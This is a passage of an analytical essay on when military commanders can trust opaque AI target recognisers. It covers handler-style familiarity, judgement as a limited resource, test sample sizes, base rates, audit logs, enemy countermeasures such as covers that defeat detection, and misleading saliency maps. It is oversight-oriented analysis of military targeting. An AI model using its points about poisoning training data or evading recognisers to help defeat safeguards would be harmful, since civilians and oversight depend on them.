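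Wood draws on research by Malle and Ullman, who found that people use the word "trust" for four qualities: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. A system that finds vehicles in every test may be capable and reliable, yet ignore civilians nearby. One that holds fire more often may look less capable but be safer to use. An opaque system could earn most of these kinds of trust through its behaviour, just as people do even though nobody can inspect their reasoning.

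Wood also lists ways the comparison fails. An error in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, unlike a frightened dog's mistake. An enemy can poison training data. Soldiers may also grow too attached to a machine bought to take risks in their place. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

A more important difference for yes-or-no advice is that a dog's behaviour gives its handler cues about what it has detected. In the 2024 paper, Wood describes six ways his Labrador, Buddy, sniffs. Fast, frantic sniffing means Buddy knows there is food nearby, so Wood puts him on the leash. A recogniser that displays only "tank" gives its operator no such cues. The comparison with dog handling is therefore a reason to show scores, rival labels and changes from one frame to the next, even if the software never explains them.

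Frequent updates also make software harder to get to know than a dog. The Maven Smart System had a 90-day development cycle. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, far too many to take part in its training. An army could give each headquarters a few handlers who tested every new version and could suspend it, but most people receiving target labels would still depend on someone else's familiarity with the software.

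Wood now gives explanations a larger role than he did in 2024. He accepts that they could help a handler who already knows the system, though they might also give false reassurance. He concludes that only research on real teams can settle the question.

### Judgement as a limited supply

Wood and Rebera add a rule for when to use an opaque system at all. They treat a commander's judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue and difficult decisions and recovers with rest. Under their rule, a commander should leave the opaque system off by default and use it only if she expects to run out of judgement before making all the necessary decisions, and if neither colleagues nor more predictable software can take on enough of the work.

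Suppose a commander has 100 units of judgement for the day and expects her decisions to need 80. If the enemy opens a second front that needs another 50, she will be 30 short. She might then let an opaque system launch interceptors at incoming missiles and drones, which frees her to decide about targets that could include people. She could also limit where and when the system operates. These limits should be tighter if she knows little about how it works, and she should not use it if she cannot tell what mistakes it might make.

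This gives her a reason to delegate the narrowest task that solves the problem. But nobody can measure judgement precisely, and a tired commander may be bad at noticing how tired she is. Wood and Rebera also conclude that anyone who has delegated a task should finish the day with almost no judgement left, because otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. That would leave her with almost nothing in reserve for surprises or for checking the software's work. She would be wiser to plan for a margin, even if this means delegating some tasks she could just about have managed.

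They offer judgement as a complement to technical safeguards and institutional rules, not a replacement. They also accept that explanations can help a commander choose the right limits, so they do not entirely reject explanation in favour of training.

### What would the substitutes have to achieve?

Tests can replace some of what an explanation provides, but they need many cases. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that a recogniser is wrong less than 1% of the time in a certain kind of terrain. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The recogniser must label 299 test objects without a mistake. If it makes one mistake, the army needs 473 objects in total. To establish an error rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 objects without a mistake.

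Each result applies only to conditions like those in the test, so testing a system against the 1% standard in 20 combinations of terrain and season would take about 6,000 objects. A headquarters that used a language model for 20 kinds of task would likewise need about 6,000 checked answers for each new model, or 200 a day if it had to finish within the 30 days that the Department of War allows.

Tests run in the wrong conditions may be a poor guide to how a system will perform on a real mission. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that nobody can reliably predict how trained systems will behave outside the conditions of their training. It contrasts them with older air-defence systems, whose logic investigators could at least read after an accident. The group accepts a serious case for military autonomy but is concerned about extending it from the narrow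 setting of air defence to ground operations and cities.

Limiting where a system is used and on which types of target can keep it closer to the conditions in which it passed its tests. Such limits can also make its "yes" answers more reliable by excluding places where targets are rare. The earlier recogniser, with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, was right in only 16% of its "yes" answers when 1 vehicle in 100 was a target. For at least 90% of its "yes" answers to be right, about 32% of the vehicles or more must be targets. A commander could approve the recogniser for a front line where most vehicles are military and forbid it in a town.

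Such limits depend on an estimate of the share of targets, and that estimate may be wrong. A limit on target type may also fail to account for what surrounds the target. Salmanowitz describes loitering munitions (weapons that circle while they search) that attack only radars but cannot recognise civilians standing beside a radar. Someone still has to check the area before each attack.

An army can also choose a model whose reasoning people can follow. This is easy with a route planner, which can show how it scored each route. It is harder with a radar recogniser, because the concepts it names may not explain its answers. Wood and Rebera recommend that commanders turn first to deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. Determinism makes a system easier to test, but it does not make the reasoning easier to follow, because a trained neural network can also be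 deterministic.

Audit logs can protect people from future mistakes, though they come too late for those already hit. If investigators find that a recogniser has mislabelled farm vehicles three times in a week, commanders can suspend it or forbid its use in farmland. The logs must include rejected recommendations as well as accepted ones, so that investigators can tell whether reviewers ever say no. Klasing said evidence of this was hard to find.

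### Can a record of accuracy justify a single strike?

Suppose 98 of every 100 vehicles on a road are military. A gunner who fires at every vehicle without looking will be right 98% of the time, but will also fire at every civilian vehicle. The law does not allow this, because the gunner has made no attempt to distinguish between the vehicles. A recogniser with the same accuracy may be much better if its "yes" depends on the vehicle and it would usually answer "no" to a civilian one.

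But a recogniser can come close to the gunner's method without anyone noticing. The most accurate radar network that Li and colleagues examined relied heavily on the grass behind the vehicles to reach 98% accuracy. In a war, such accuracy could mean that the software was recognising the kind of field where tanks had stood before. An army therefore needs to know something about how a system works before treating its past accuracy as evidence about the vehicle now in view. Engineers can find this out before deployment, which supports Wood's view of who needs explanations most.

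An overall record can also hide differences between cases. Suppose a recogniser makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers, 5 on 900 clear images and 15 on 100 blurred ones. It is right 98% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time on blurred images. A commander with a blurred image should use the lower figure. To do this, the commander needs an indication of image quality and a separate record for each level of it, but not an explanation of the recogniser's reasoning.

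A commander must still consider other evidence, even when the system has a very good record on the right kind of image. If a label has been right in 999 of 1,000 similar cases but the video shows children climbing out of the vehicle, the video matters more. Small error rates also leave many victims when a military strikes thousands of targets. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). If 1% of the labels behind that many strikes were wrong, more than 130 targets would be wrong.

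### What if the enemy adapts?

Tests measure how a system handles the cases in the test, but an enemy will look for other cases that it handles badly. Suppose a recogniser detects 95% of tanks, and the enemy discovers a cover that lowers the rate to 10% for any tank wearing it. If the enemy covers half of its tanks, the overall detection rate falls to 52.5% (half of 95% plus half of 10%), even though the software is the same and every earlier test result was correct.

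Handlers who try to break the system may find the weakness first. They will search more efficiently if they know which features the system relies on, so explanations that engineers produce in the laboratory can improve the tests. Explanations on the operator's screen help less here, because a saliency map can only explain a detection. If the cover makes the recogniser miss the tank, the operator sees no label to question.

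Armies can reduce this risk by testing the recogniser throughout a war on vehicles that ground troops or another sensor have identified independently. In a random sample of 50 tanks, it would miss two or three on average if it still worked, and about 24 once the new covers were in use. Anyone collecting the sample would see the difference within a day. Until then, commanders would need to avoid treating a "no" as proof that an area was clear.

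### When is a misleading explanation worse than none?

Wood describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software produced two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog. One showed the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky, and the other showed the evidence that it was a transverse flute. The maps were very similar. An operator who saw only the husky map would probably have found it convincing.

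Whether such explanations do more harm than good depends on how often they accompany wrong answers. Suppose operators catch 40% of wrong labels when they see no explanation. A faithful explanation raises this to 70%, because it reveals the weak evidence, and a misleading one lowers it to 10%. If m is the share of wrong labels that come with a misleading explanation, operators with explanations catch

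0.7(1 − m) + 0.1m = 0.7 − 0.6m

of the wrong labels. This equals 40% when m is 0.5. With these invented rates, explanations help if fewer than half of the wrong labels come with a misleading one, and do harm if more than half do.

The share of misleading maps can be much higher among wrong labels than overall. If a recogniser gives 980 right answers with faithful maps and 20 wrong answers with misleading ones, 98% of its maps are faithful, but operators would catch only 10% of the errors. A developer who reports only the overall figure could therefore make a harmful display look safe. To measure the share among wrong labels, testers have to examine the explanations for errors separately. They then have to check with real crews how each kind of explanation changes how many errors the crews catch and how many right answers they reject.
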